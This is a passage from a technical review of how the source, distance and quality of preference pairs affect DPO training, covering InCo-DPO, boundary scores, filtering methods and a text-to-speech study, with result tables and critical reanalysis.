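The averages may be nearly equal because opposite effects on different tasks offset each other. Li and Khashabi sorted the AlpacaEval instructions into categories and compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version trained on the model's own samples scored 5.72 points higher in mathematics and 7.02 higher in coding. The version trained on the dataset's responses scored 2.85 points higher in creative writing and 3.29 higher in recommendations.

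One possible reason is that training on a model's own wrong answers targets mistakes it actually makes, while creative writing benefits from ideas the model wouldn't have produced. The evidence for the split is thin, though. If a category contained 50 instructions, the standard error of its win rate could be over 6 points, larger than most of these differences. The scores also come from a judge comparing answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, not from checking solutions, and none of the eight other benchmarks is a dedicated test of mathematics or coding. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, which used test cases to check solutions, training mostly on the models' own samples made them worse.

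The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Li and Khashabi compared training on the model's own samples with training on another source, whereas the APPS experiment compared it with no preference training. The model's own samples could be the better source for code and still reduce performance with a particular loss and hyperparameters.

### Two outside sources with opposite results

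An experiment in speech synthesis shows that the choice of outside source for the responses can matter a great deal. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. In each pair, the rejected response was the model's own sample, and the chosen one was either a real recording or speech from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger synthesiser. Nobody ranked the responses individually; the researchers assumed that the outside speech was better.

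The table shows the results for DPO at β = 0.1. Word error rate is the percentage of words that speech recognition software gets wrong in the output, so lower is better. The last column gives the change in the model's log-likelihood of the outside speech, in nats per token.

| Model | Chosen speech | Error rate, LibriTTS | Error rate, SEED | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | None (before DPO) | 3.87% | 4.27% | |
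| CosyVoice | Recordings | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.27% | 2.60% | −0.318 |
| GPT-SoVITS | None (before DPO) | 9.50% | 4.27% | |
| GPT-SoVITS | Recordings | 18.12% | 5.25% | −0.685 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 7.54% | 4.46% | −0.033 |

CosyVoice's output became less intelligible when the chosen speech came from recordings and more intelligible when it came from Qwen3-TTS, though both were outside sources. Speech quality is a likely reason. The Qwen3-TTS speech had a lower error rate than the recordings before conversion into CosyVoice's tokens, and it kept its advantage afterward, while the recordings largely lost theirs. The log-likelihood of the chosen speech fell by similar amounts in both runs, so a practitioner could not have used it to tell which run had worked.

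With the recordings as the chosen responses, lowering β to 0.01 raised CosyVoice's error rate to 29.78% on LibriTTS and 63.02% on SEED. In theory, a smaller β gives the policy more room to learn an unlikely chosen response before the pair saturates. Here, the log-likelihood of the recordings fell by 3.5 nats per token, and that of the model's original samples, which were the rejected responses, fell by 22.3. The lower β instead let the policy suppress the rejected speech further, and the probability moved to output that resembled neither. Two other losses, APO-zero and NCA, which treat the chosen and rejected responses separately, kept the LibriTTS error rate below 3.8% with the same source of chosen speech and the same β, so the harm depended on the loss as well as the data.

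Vu and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance by starting each chosen response with outside speech and letting the model continue it. They trained on these hybrids for one epoch, then switched to the full outside speech, paired with fresh rejected samples. For CosyVoice, this reduced the harm from using recordings as the outside speech, lowering the error rate from 4.59% to 4.26%. But it removed the benefit of using speech from Qwen3-TTS, raising the error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%.

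The second stage removed that benefit, raising the error rate by 1.04 percentage points (95% interval 0.68 to 1.50). The policy had improved by then, so using its fresh samples as rejected responses may have trained it away from those improvements. This explanation is a guess, because the second stage also changed the chosen responses and reset the optimiser. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fresh samples make good rejected responses.

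Under the two-stage method, GPT-SoVITS's LibriTTS error rate fell from 18.12% to 9.50%, which seems to be a complete recovery from the harm done by recordings. The result is suspicious, however, because all four losses produced the same speaker-similarity and quality scores as the untrained model to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely if training had changed the output.

### What else changes with the source

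Even the best-controlled source swap changes several properties of the pairs at once, and response quality is usually the most important. In Li and Khashabi's experiment, the responses in the mixture had an average reward-model score of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for Llama's own samples at temperature 1. The mixture could have performed better because its responses were better, regardless of their distance from the model.

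Diversity changes too, because UltraFeedback's responses to a prompt come from several models. Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own samples more varied by raising the temperature from 1 to 3, which lowered the win rate from 26.94% to 26.18%. Asking the model for a different answer each time lowered it to 21.41%, which is below the model's win rate before DPO. Both methods also lowered the reward scores, so the experiment doesn't show what more variety would do at equal quality.

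The reward gap between the two responses in a pair depends on how many candidates the labeller chooses from. Public datasets offer a few responses per prompt, but someone generating their own samples can draw as many as they like and keep the best and worst. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random samples differ by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of four differ by 2.06. A resampled dataset may therefore have clearer contrasts simply because of this selection. But two samples from one model may also be so similar that the label is nearly random, whereas responses from a strong and a weak model are easy to tell apart.

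One source may also have longer chosen responses than the other. A length-controlled win rate corrects for length in the final evaluation but not in the training pairs. Li and Khashabi found that the advantage of using the model's own samples didn't grow with the length of the trained model's answers. Output length is therefore unlikely to explain their task results, but this check doesn't address length differences in the training data.

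Experiments that swap the source of the pairs often change the labeller too, as Xu and colleagues' safety experiment did. Relabelling both sources with the same judge, as Li and Khashabi did with UltraFeedback, removes this difference, although the judge may still be more accurate on one source than the other.

Selecting pairs from a single dataset avoids some of these changes. Li and Khashabi kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback according to different criteria and trained Llama on each selection. Choosing pairs with the highest total reward worked better than choosing those with the highest log-probability under the starting model, except when they kept half the data. This doesn't clearly show that quality matters more than closeness, because their measure of closeness added the total log-probabilities of both responses, which strongly favoured short ones. A fairer test would compare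 responses of similar length and quality, and *InCo-DPO* and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* come closer to doing this.

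## Experiments that separate distance from response quality

Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, generally writes better answers than Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma is unlikely to write those answers. Training Gemma on Qwen's answers instead of its own therefore changes both quality and distance. For InCo-DPO, Wang and colleagues measured quality with the ArmoRM reward model and distance with the consistency weight, then built datasets that combined the two in different proportions.

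### Borrowing the opening of a better answer

In InCo-DPO, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the policy finishes it. The idea came from a check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, and these inflate the correlation because their two rewards are identical.

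One prompt asked for a specific event in which the model had a positive impact on someone's life. On its own, the policy generated an explanation that a language model has no personal experiences. When it had to continue from Qwen's opening words, "A few years ago", it generated a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics, and the reward rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewriting, in which the policy receives Qwen's full answer and writes an improved version. For every source, they collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and used the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses as the pair. The win rates are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled.

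| Model | Source of the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None (before DPO) | | | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Own samples | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Own rewrites of Qwen's answers | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Own continuations of Qwen's openings | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
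| Llama-3-8B | None (before DPO) | | | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Own samples | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Own continuations of Qwen's openings | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |

A reward difference of 0.004 is about a quarter of the average gap between the chosen and rejected continuations in a pair, which is about 0.015.

For Gemma, Qwen's answers and the continuations have almost the same reward but very different weights, 0.54 and 0.90. Training on the continuations gave a higher win rate than training on Qwen's answers, by 6.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 points on Arena-Hard. This is some of the best evidence that distance matters when quality is roughly constant. Gemma's own samples have almost the same weight as the continuations but a different reward, and training on the continuations gave win rates 3.5 and 4.0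 points higher on the same two benchmarks.

The four Gemma results on AlpacaEval 2 fit a simple linear relationship, in which an increase of 0.1 in consistency weight corresponds to about 2 more points and an increase of 0.001 in reward to about 1.2. By these rates, moving from Qwen's answers to Gemma's own samples would gain 7.4 points from closeness and lose 4.8 from lower reward, which matches the observed net gain of 2.6. This relationship only describes four noisy results, each with a standard error of up to 1.7 points. By the same rates, continuation should not have helped Llama-3, but it scored 2.5 points higher than training on Llama-3's own samples.

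Gemma wrote every token of the rewritten answers, but their weight of 0.68 is closer to that of Qwen's text than to that of Gemma's ordinary samples. Gemma wrote them with Qwen's answer in the prompt, and they are less likely without it. A policy can therefore produce text that isn't typical of it. The success of rewriting also depended on the wording of the instruction. The prompt that worked for Gemma didn't work for Llama-3, and could even produce answers with lower rewards than ordinary samples.

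### How far the continuation result can be trusted

Wang and colleagues tuned the continuation runs more than the runs on the model's own samples. They searched over four learning rates and prefixes of 2, 4 or 8 tokens for continuations, but used hyperparameters that an earlier paper recommended for own samples. If they chose which setting to report by its benchmark score, picking the best of several noisy results would overstate the advantage of continuations. This bias would matter more for the 3.5-point lead over own samples than for the 6.1-point lead over Qwen's answers.

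Sampling temperature also differed, at 0.8 for own samples and 0.6 for continuations. Wang and colleagues chose the lower temperature to make up for the likelihood lost to the borrowed tokens. They also tested other temperatures with Gemma and four-token prefixes:

| Temperature | AlpacaEval 2 | Consistency weight | Reward gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.9 | 0.91 | 0.0148 |
| 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.90 | 0.0153 |
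| 0.7 | 72.4 | 0.88 | 0.0157 |
| 0.8 | 70.6 | 0.86 | 0.0162 |

All four runs beat the 68.4 from own samples, so the lead does not depend on one temperature. The lead shrinks to 2.2 points at 0.8, the temperature used for own samples.

These runs also vary distance while the average reward stays at about 0.150. The win rates span only 1.8 points, about one standard error, so they are as consistent with distance having no effect over this narrow range as with Wang and colleagues' interpretation, a trade-off between too little contrast at low temperatures and too much distance at high ones.

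The consistency weight is not very sensitive to a strange opening. In a 300-token response, a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 corresponds to 17 extra nats. If the four borrowed tokens accounted for all of them, the policy would be about 24 million times less likely to write that opening than a typical one of its own. Continuations may therefore be much less typical of the policy than their weight suggests, although they are not unlikely throughout.

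Longer prefixes moved the data further from the policy without adding much quality. The reward rose quickly up to about 10 tokens, then slowly up to 50, and fell beyond that, while the consistency weight declined throughout. The smoothed win-rate curve peaked between 2 and 10 tokens.

If the DPO runs on Qwen's answers used β = 0.01, as the runs on continuations did, early saturation is unlikely to explain why Qwen's answers did worse. At that β, a pair keeps contributing to the gradient until the policy's margin has shifted by hundreds of nats. The disadvantage probably had another cause, such as probability moving to responses outside the pairs.

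### Other sources and weaker models

The choice of outside model mattered more than whether the answers came from Qwen or from Gemma itself. Gemma's win rate was 65.9 after training on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, almost the same as with Qwen, but only 57.2 with answers from Athene-70B. Wang and colleagues take the Athene result as a sign that off-policy training is unstable. They report neither a reward nor a consistency weight for Athene's answers, so those answers could have been further from Gemma, worse, or both. Training on Gemma's continuations of Athene's openings gave a win rate of 70.1, so whatever made Athene's full answers less useful did little harm when only the first few tokens came from Athene.

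The results also depended on the prompts. Gemma's own samples beat Qwen's answers by 3.7 points on prompts from HelpSteer2 but by only 0.3 on prompts from Infinity-Preference, another public dataset. Continuations beat both sources on both sets of prompts.

For Gemma-2-2B, Qwen's answers and the model's own samples had nearly equal win rates, at 50.67 and 50.37, while continuations reached 56.08. The near tie may be because a smaller model's own samples leave more room for improvement, so better outside answers can make up for their distance.

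Qwen's answers clearly won for a version of Mistral 7B that had supervised fine-tuning but little other post-training. Wang and colleagues argue that distribution shift matters less for such a model, so quality outweighs it. But they did not report consistency weights for this model. Qwen's answers may have been just as far from Mistral as from Gemma, but so much better than Mistral's own that the distance didn't matter.

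Wang and colleagues always used a strong model's answer as the chosen response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one, and got worse results than when they used only the policy's samples. They suggest that this wrongly rejected some good policy samples, but they had already removed pairs in which the policy's sample had the higher reward. Two mechanisms from the theory of DPO could also explain the result. Training may have exaggerated the stylistic differences between the two models, or moved probability to responses outside the pairs.

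Vu and colleagues, who adapted continuation to speech synthesis, used likelihood to decide how much outside speech to keep. They looked for the longest prefix at which the typical hybrid's average surprisal was no more than 0.69 nats per token above that of the model's own sample, meaning that its per-token probability was at least half as high. Such a threshold can limit distance, but it doesn't measure speech quality, so it can't identify which outside speech is worth keeping. The hybrids they trained on kept 40% to 80% of the outside tokens, compared with the handful that worked for text, and did not consistently improve on training with full outside speech.

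### The same dataset helps one model and not another

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on UltraFeedback's responses with DPO on the model's own samples, using three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had extensive post-training, while a 7B Zephyr checkpoint based on Mistral and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only supervised fine-tuning. PairRM labelled both kinds of pairs, and each round was one epoch of DPO at β = 0.01. In the second round, the model from the first round became the new reference and generated new samples if that round trained on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

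| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own samples | Own samples | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

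After one round, Llama-3 scored 6.3 points higher with its own samples than with UltraFeedback, while Zephyr scored 7.1 points higher with UltraFeedback. Phi-2 also did better with UltraFeedback, but neither source improved it much, so its results are weak evidence about which data to use.

Distance alone doesn't readily explain the reversal. On 2,000 prompts, Llama-3 gave its own sample a higher probability than an UltraFeedback response in 91% of comparisons, Zephyr in 89% and Phi-2 in 87%. UltraFeedback was off-policy for all three models by this measure, yet it was the better source for two of them. The measure is crude because it records only which response was more likely, not by how much. If Sun and colleagues compared total probabilities, the measure also favours models that write short answers.

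Longer responses may explain some of Zephyr's improvement. Training on UltraFeedback made its AlpacaEval answers 2.3 times as long on average, while training on its own samples made them 1.6 times as long. The win rates correct for judges' preference for length, but a very terse model may also become more useful when it learns to write fuller answers.

The Llama-3 result also differs from those of similar experiments. Li and Khashabi found almost no difference between UltraFeedback's responses and the model's own samples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In InCo-DPO, Llama-3's own samples beat Qwen's answers by only 1.2 points. Responses from a strong outside model may make up for distance better than UltraFeedback's older, mixed pool, which would explain the InCo-DPO result. This would not explain Li and Khashabi's near-tie, because they also used UltraFeedback. They used a different version of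 Llama and a much larger reward model than PairRM, and either could be the reason.

### A control with another model's answers

To see what made UltraFeedback useful to Zephyr, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. Like UltraFeedback's responses, these came from outside Zephyr, but both responses in each pair came from the same model, as they do in pairs of Zephyr's own samples. A GPT-4 judge preferred a random Llama-3 answer to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time, so the Llama-3 answers were better on average.

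| Zephyr's training data | Win rate in the first round | Win rate in the second round, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3's answers | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Own samples | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, Llama-3's answers were no more useful than Zephyr's own, even though Llama-3 is a stronger model. Neither outside authorship nor better text alone therefore explains UltraFeedback's advantage. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the order reversed and UltraFeedback became the least useful source.

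Sun and colleagues explain this with a two-stage hypothesis. In the first stage, "preference injection", a model has learned little about what the judge prefers and gains most from diverse pairs. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it has learned the general preferences and gains more from high-quality responses. They place Phi-2 in the first stage throughout and Llama-3 in the second from the start, and say Zephyr moves from the first to the second after training on UltraFeedback.

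Their measure of diversity makes the first part harder to interpret because it doesn't measure how varied the text is. It is a margin, the average difference between a model's log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, which they tracked during training. The margin fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback but stayed near zero for Llama-3's answers and Zephyr's own samples. Two samples from one model may be too alike for PairRM to label reliably, so UltraFeedback may have worked better at first because its pairs had clearer contrasts.

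In the second round, training on Zephyr's own samples gave a length-corrected win rate 4 points higher than training on Llama-3's answers, which could be an effect of distance. But the raw win rates were almost identical, at 36.9 and 37.0 respectively, so the advantage depends on the length correction. Sun and colleagues also didn't compare the quality of Llama-3's answers with that of Zephyr's new samples.

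### What the boundary score measures

Sun and colleagues propose a test that tells a practitioner which source to use before training. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts from the preference dataset, 2,000 in their experiments, and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have the judge compare each own sample with each of the dataset's two responses, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
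3. Calculate the share of comparisons that the own samples win. Above one half, train on own samples; below it, train on the dataset.

With $N$ prompts, the boundary score is

$$B=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i^{\text{own}}\text{ to }y_j^{\text{data}}\big]$$

Sun and colleagues' scores and algorithm agree only if $B$ is the share of comparisons won by the model's own samples, although the formula printed beside their results gives the dataset's share. Llama-3 started at 0.62, so its samples won about 4,960 of 8,000 comparisons. Zephyr started at 0.40 and Phi-2 at 0.23. Sun and colleagues estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO.

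Their derivation starts from an ideal policy $\pi_G$ whose log-probabilities reproduce the judge's preferences, so that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x))$. The better source is the one whose ranking of responses by probability agrees more often with the judge's. Nobody can compute these probabilities for UltraFeedback's mixture of writers, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source always gives its own responses the higher probability. Under this assumption, the current policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's own sample, so the calculation only requires counting how often that happens.

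The boundary score therefore does not depend on likelihood, so a dataset can get the same score whether its responses are slightly or extremely improbable under the policy. The score measures relative quality according to one judge, so that judge's errors will affect it.

Adding Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B gives five models with three starting points each, and the score still predicted the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. In four of those 14, though, the sources differed by less than 0.6 points, and the three starting points for each model are not independent tests. Most of the models with scores below one half were also small or lightly trained, so a rule such as "use the dataset for weak models" would have done almost as well.

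The error came from Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Its score of 0.58 favoured another such round, but that raised the win rate by only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the model's own samples, which won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons judged by GPT-4. The 0.58 and the 46% don't necessarily conflict, because the score compares the model's samples with both of the dataset's responses, while the GPT-4 check, if it followed their earlier method, used only the chosen ones. A model's samples can be better than the average response in a dataset but worse than the chosen responses, which DPO teaches the model to favour.

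Relative quality also can't predict when the training method itself will fail. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 in a second round of training on its own samples, even though the score of 0.66 favoured those samples. The win rate did not collapse like this when DPO was used from the corresponding starting point.

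### Changing one response at a time

InCo-DPO and the boundary-score experiments change both responses in a pair at once, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes experiments that change only one. Training started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a later version of that dataset, and Mistral models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five per prompt from best to worst. A second set of pairs came from applying the same procedure to Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

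| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response from worst to high lowered it by only 2.9 points, even though the rejected response's reward changed by 5.3 and the chosen response's by 4.0.

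A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports six more datasets, some of which share the same chosen responses:

| Average reward of chosen responses | Reward gap within pairs | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
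| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

In these data, the quality of the chosen responses clearly mattered more than the size of the gap. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly fixed, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were fixed.

Much of the benefit didn't require DPO's contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses reached a win rate of 35.8. DPO reached 37.6 with the same chosen responses and rejected responses that the current policy generated throughout training. This agrees with the paper's theorem that such training is close to fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

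However, higher reward doesn't always make better pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports DPO runs on pairs from the starting model's own samples, using either the best and worst of six samples according to ArmoRM or two of the six at random. The random pairs gave better results in multiple cases, even though their chosen responses were worse on average. Choosing extremes may also select responses that the reward model misjudged, or exaggerate traits that it scores highly.

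*What Matters in Data for DPO?* did not measure how likely the responses were under Tulu in any of its experiments. Choosing responses by rank probably also changed which models wrote them, since stronger models' responses would tend to rank higher. In InCo-DPO, the answers with the highest reward were also the furthest from the policy. If the same was true in the Tulu experiments, performance improved even as the chosen responses became more distant, and the results underestimate the value of quality. If the best responses were closer to Tulu, some of the apparent benefit of quality came from lower distance.

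### Adding a small share of own samples

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also tests replacing part of UltraFeedback. Tulu generated eight responses to each prompt in a 10% or 20% subset, and the reward model selected the best. According to the published algorithm, if this sample scored above the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the sample replaced the rejected response.

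| Quality of the dataset's chosen responses | No own samples | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

With high-quality data, a 10% share added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and raising it to 20% added nothing more. With the 10% share, the score rose from 80.8 to 82.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell from 58.6 to 56.7 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

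The benefit of adding the model's own samples to low-quality data is even smaller than it looks. The comparison uses the low tier's score of 25.8 as its baseline, but the average reward of the data's chosen responses matches that of the medium tier, which scored 26.7 without the model's own samples. Against the medium tier, adding them gained only 1.0 or 0.7 points.

It isn't clear why mixing helped, because the algorithm can improve the chosen response, make the rejected response harder to beat, and bring part of the data closer to the policy. Elsewhere, the paper describes the policy's own samples as rejected responses and says that the chosen ones stayed the same, which conflicts with the algorithm. If only the rejected responses changed, better chosen responses can't explain the improvement, and the result is harder to reconcile with InCo-DPO's poor results from pairing outside answers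 with the policy's own samples. However, every pair had this form in that InCo-DPO experiment, while at most a fifth would here.

### What remains entangled

Of these studies, only InCo-DPO reports both a reward and a likelihood-based distance for its main data sources, but equal average reward doesn't guarantee equal quality. ArmoRM gave the invented tutoring story almost three times the reward of the truthful answer that a language model has no such experiences. ArmoRM also selected the pairs, so its biases affect both the measured quality and what the model learns. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard add a separate judge, but that judge may share some of these biases.

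The averages also don't show which response is distant. A consistency weight of 0.6 could come from pairs in which both responses are fairly unlikely, or from pairs in which one is typical and the other very unusual, and theory predicts different effects in the two cases. Neither the average weight nor the average reward shows whether one source has longer responses, more varied wording or a style that always appears on the chosen side.

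One way to keep more of these properties fixed is to edit the policy's own answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) has a stronger model revise an answer from the policy, then uses the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In a comparison dataset, the same stronger model writes the chosen response from scratch. The revisions stay closer to the policy's wording. The study measured this closeness by the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses, which was much higher for revisions than for any other kind of pair.

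Overlap does not directly measure likelihood under the reference policy, and a revision may differ in quality from an answer written from scratch. A more direct test of distance would score both with the reference policy and keep only prompts where they had similar rewards and lengths. The remaining confound would be the contrast between the answers in each pair, because a lightly revised answer resembles the one it replaces. In a third set, the stronger model could write an answer and then a slightly worse version of it, giving pairs that are distant from the policy but similar to each other.

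## Trials of dropping, reweighting, resampling and refitting the reference

A practitioner who finds that a preference dataset lies far from the reference policy can drop the distant pairs, give them less weight, replace their responses with samples from the reference policy, or fine-tune the reference on them before DPO. Researchers have tried all four remedies since 2024, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each remedy changes more than distance. Dropping pairs, for example, also shrinks the dataset and may remove bad labels, so its benefit is hard to interpret without a second run that drops the same number of pairs at random.

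### Filtering by perplexity

Kutalev and Markoff ran the most direct test of dropping. Their filter keeps a pair only if both responses have a perplexity below the 95th percentile for the model's own samples on that type of task. They ran DPO on a 7B model with three datasets and compared each trained model side by side with the starting model.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Epochs | Learning rate | Wins to losses | Task types that got worse |
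|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own dataset, unfiltered | 200,000 | 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 57 to 43 | Some |
| Their own dataset plus Nectar, filtered | 380,000 | 2 | $10^{-8}$ | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
| Own samples | 11,000 | 6 | $10^{-7}$ | 64 to 36 | None |

For the own-sample dataset, the model generated several responses to each request, and Kutalev and Markoff paired the two that differed most. Three people labelled each pair, and only pairs with a unanimous label were used for training.

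Training on the filtered pairs gave the same overall result as training on the model's own samples, without any new labels, but the filter may not explain the improvement over the unfiltered run. Kutalev and Markoff's own dataset had only about 200,000 pairs, so at least 180,000 of the 380,000 filtered pairs must have come from Nectar, which the unfiltered run never used. The improvement could therefore come from Nectar's prompts, responses or GPT-4 rankings. Kutalev and Markoff also balanced the task types after filtering, which could by itself explain why fewer task types got worse.

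The training settings support the same conclusion. With 256 pairs per batch, the unfiltered run took about 780 steps, the filtered run 2,970 and the own-sample run 260. Steps multiplied by learning rate, a rough measure of how far the weights could move, came to $7.8\times10^{-5}$ for the unfiltered run, $3.0\times10^{-5}$ for the filtered run and $2.6\times10^{-5}$ for the own-sample run. By this measure, the unfiltered run, which damaged the most task types, could move the weights more than twice as far as either of the others. The settings may reflect the data, because Kutalev and Markoff tuned each run separately and considered only models whose scores on standard benchmarks had held up.

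Chance could also account for part of the difference. If each comparison used 500 prompts, the gap between 57% and 64% would have a standard error of about 3 points. With 50 prompts per task type, each task's win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, so slight losses on two task types would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

The own-sample run needed about a thirty-fifth as many pairs as the filtered run to reach the same score, but its unanimous labels on clearly different responses are much cleaner than ordinary preference data. Separating the effect of authorship from that of clean labels would require applying the same selection to pairs from other models. Isolating the filter's effect would require two more runs with the same balancing and settings, one on the unfiltered mixture of both datasets and one on a random 380,000 pairs from it.

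Kutalev and Markoff also used the filter on a narrower problem, repetition within responses. From an archive of their models' output, they built about 40,000 pairs in which the rejected response repeated itself and the chosen one did not. The filter left about 7,000 pairs for the 7B model and 6,000 for a 29B model. On requests that tend to trigger repetition, DPO on the remaining pairs cut the share of responses with repeated passages from 11.7% to 3.6% for the smaller model and from 20.4% to 8.7% for the larger one.

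So a filter can discard more than four fifths of a dataset and leave enough to teach a narrow behaviour. We don't know whether the filter helped, because there was no run on all 40,000 pairs. Looping text usually has low perplexity, so the discarded pairs probably failed the filter mostly because of their chosen responses, which the model was meant to imitate.

### Filtering by reference margin

The filter in P²-DPO removes pairs with an extreme reference margin or with perplexity above a fixed limit. The earlier calculation showed that it removed nearly all of these pairs because of their margin. Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to pairs that the model had generated itself, so it checked the preference labels more than the pairs' distance from the reference policy.

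The outside evaluator, Qwen3-Max, judged 510 of the 5,733 original pairs to be faulty. The filter dropped 287 pairs, including 236 of the faulty ones. Dropping 287 pairs at random would have removed about 26 faulty pairs, so the filter found them about nine times as often as chance would. It still left more than half of them in the data, where their share fell from 8.9% to 5.0%.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear whether this improvement in the labels affected the trained model. The change is small enough that it might be hard to detect.

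A margin cutoff also risks discarding useful pairs. A very negative margin means that the reference strongly favours the rejected response, either because the label is wrong or because the reference is. If the reference is wrong, the pair corrects one of its most confident mistakes. The reference's log-likelihoods don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs before choosing a cutoff.

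### Filtering by quality

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, drop pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the model already writes. They argue that a bad chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one, because raising the probability of a bad answer takes probability away from all the good ones, while lowering the probability of one good answer leaves the model with many others.

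Their method trains a reward model on the preference dataset. Before each epoch of DPO, the current policy writes one response to every prompt, and the reward model scores both that response and the dataset's chosen response. If the new response scores higher, the method drops the pair for the rest of training. As the policy improves, a chosen response needs a higher score for its pair to stay. The procedure resembles the boundary score of Sun and colleagues, but it is used to decide on each pair rather than on the whole dataset.

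To test it, Morimura and colleagues had small Pythia models generate their own response pairs for AlpacaFarm prompts. For the low-quality dataset, a large "gold" reward model picked the better of two samples as the chosen response. For the high-quality dataset, the reward model picked the best of 16 samples, and the researchers paired that response with a random one of the other 15. A third dataset mixed the two equally.

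If the policy has not changed and the reward model is accurate, a new sample beats the best of 2 old ones a third of the time and the best of 16 one time in 17. After ten rounds with a fresh sample each time, the filter would keep 17% of the low-quality pairs and 62% of the high-quality ones, raising the high-quality share of the mixture from 50% to about 79%. In practice the policy improves, which removes more pairs, and the reward model makes mistakes, so the filter separates the two groups less well.

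With a 1.4B model, filtered DPO on the mixed dataset performed about as well as ordinary DPO on high-quality data alone. Even on the uniformly low-quality dataset, filtering improved a 160M model by 4.1% (standard error 1.9).

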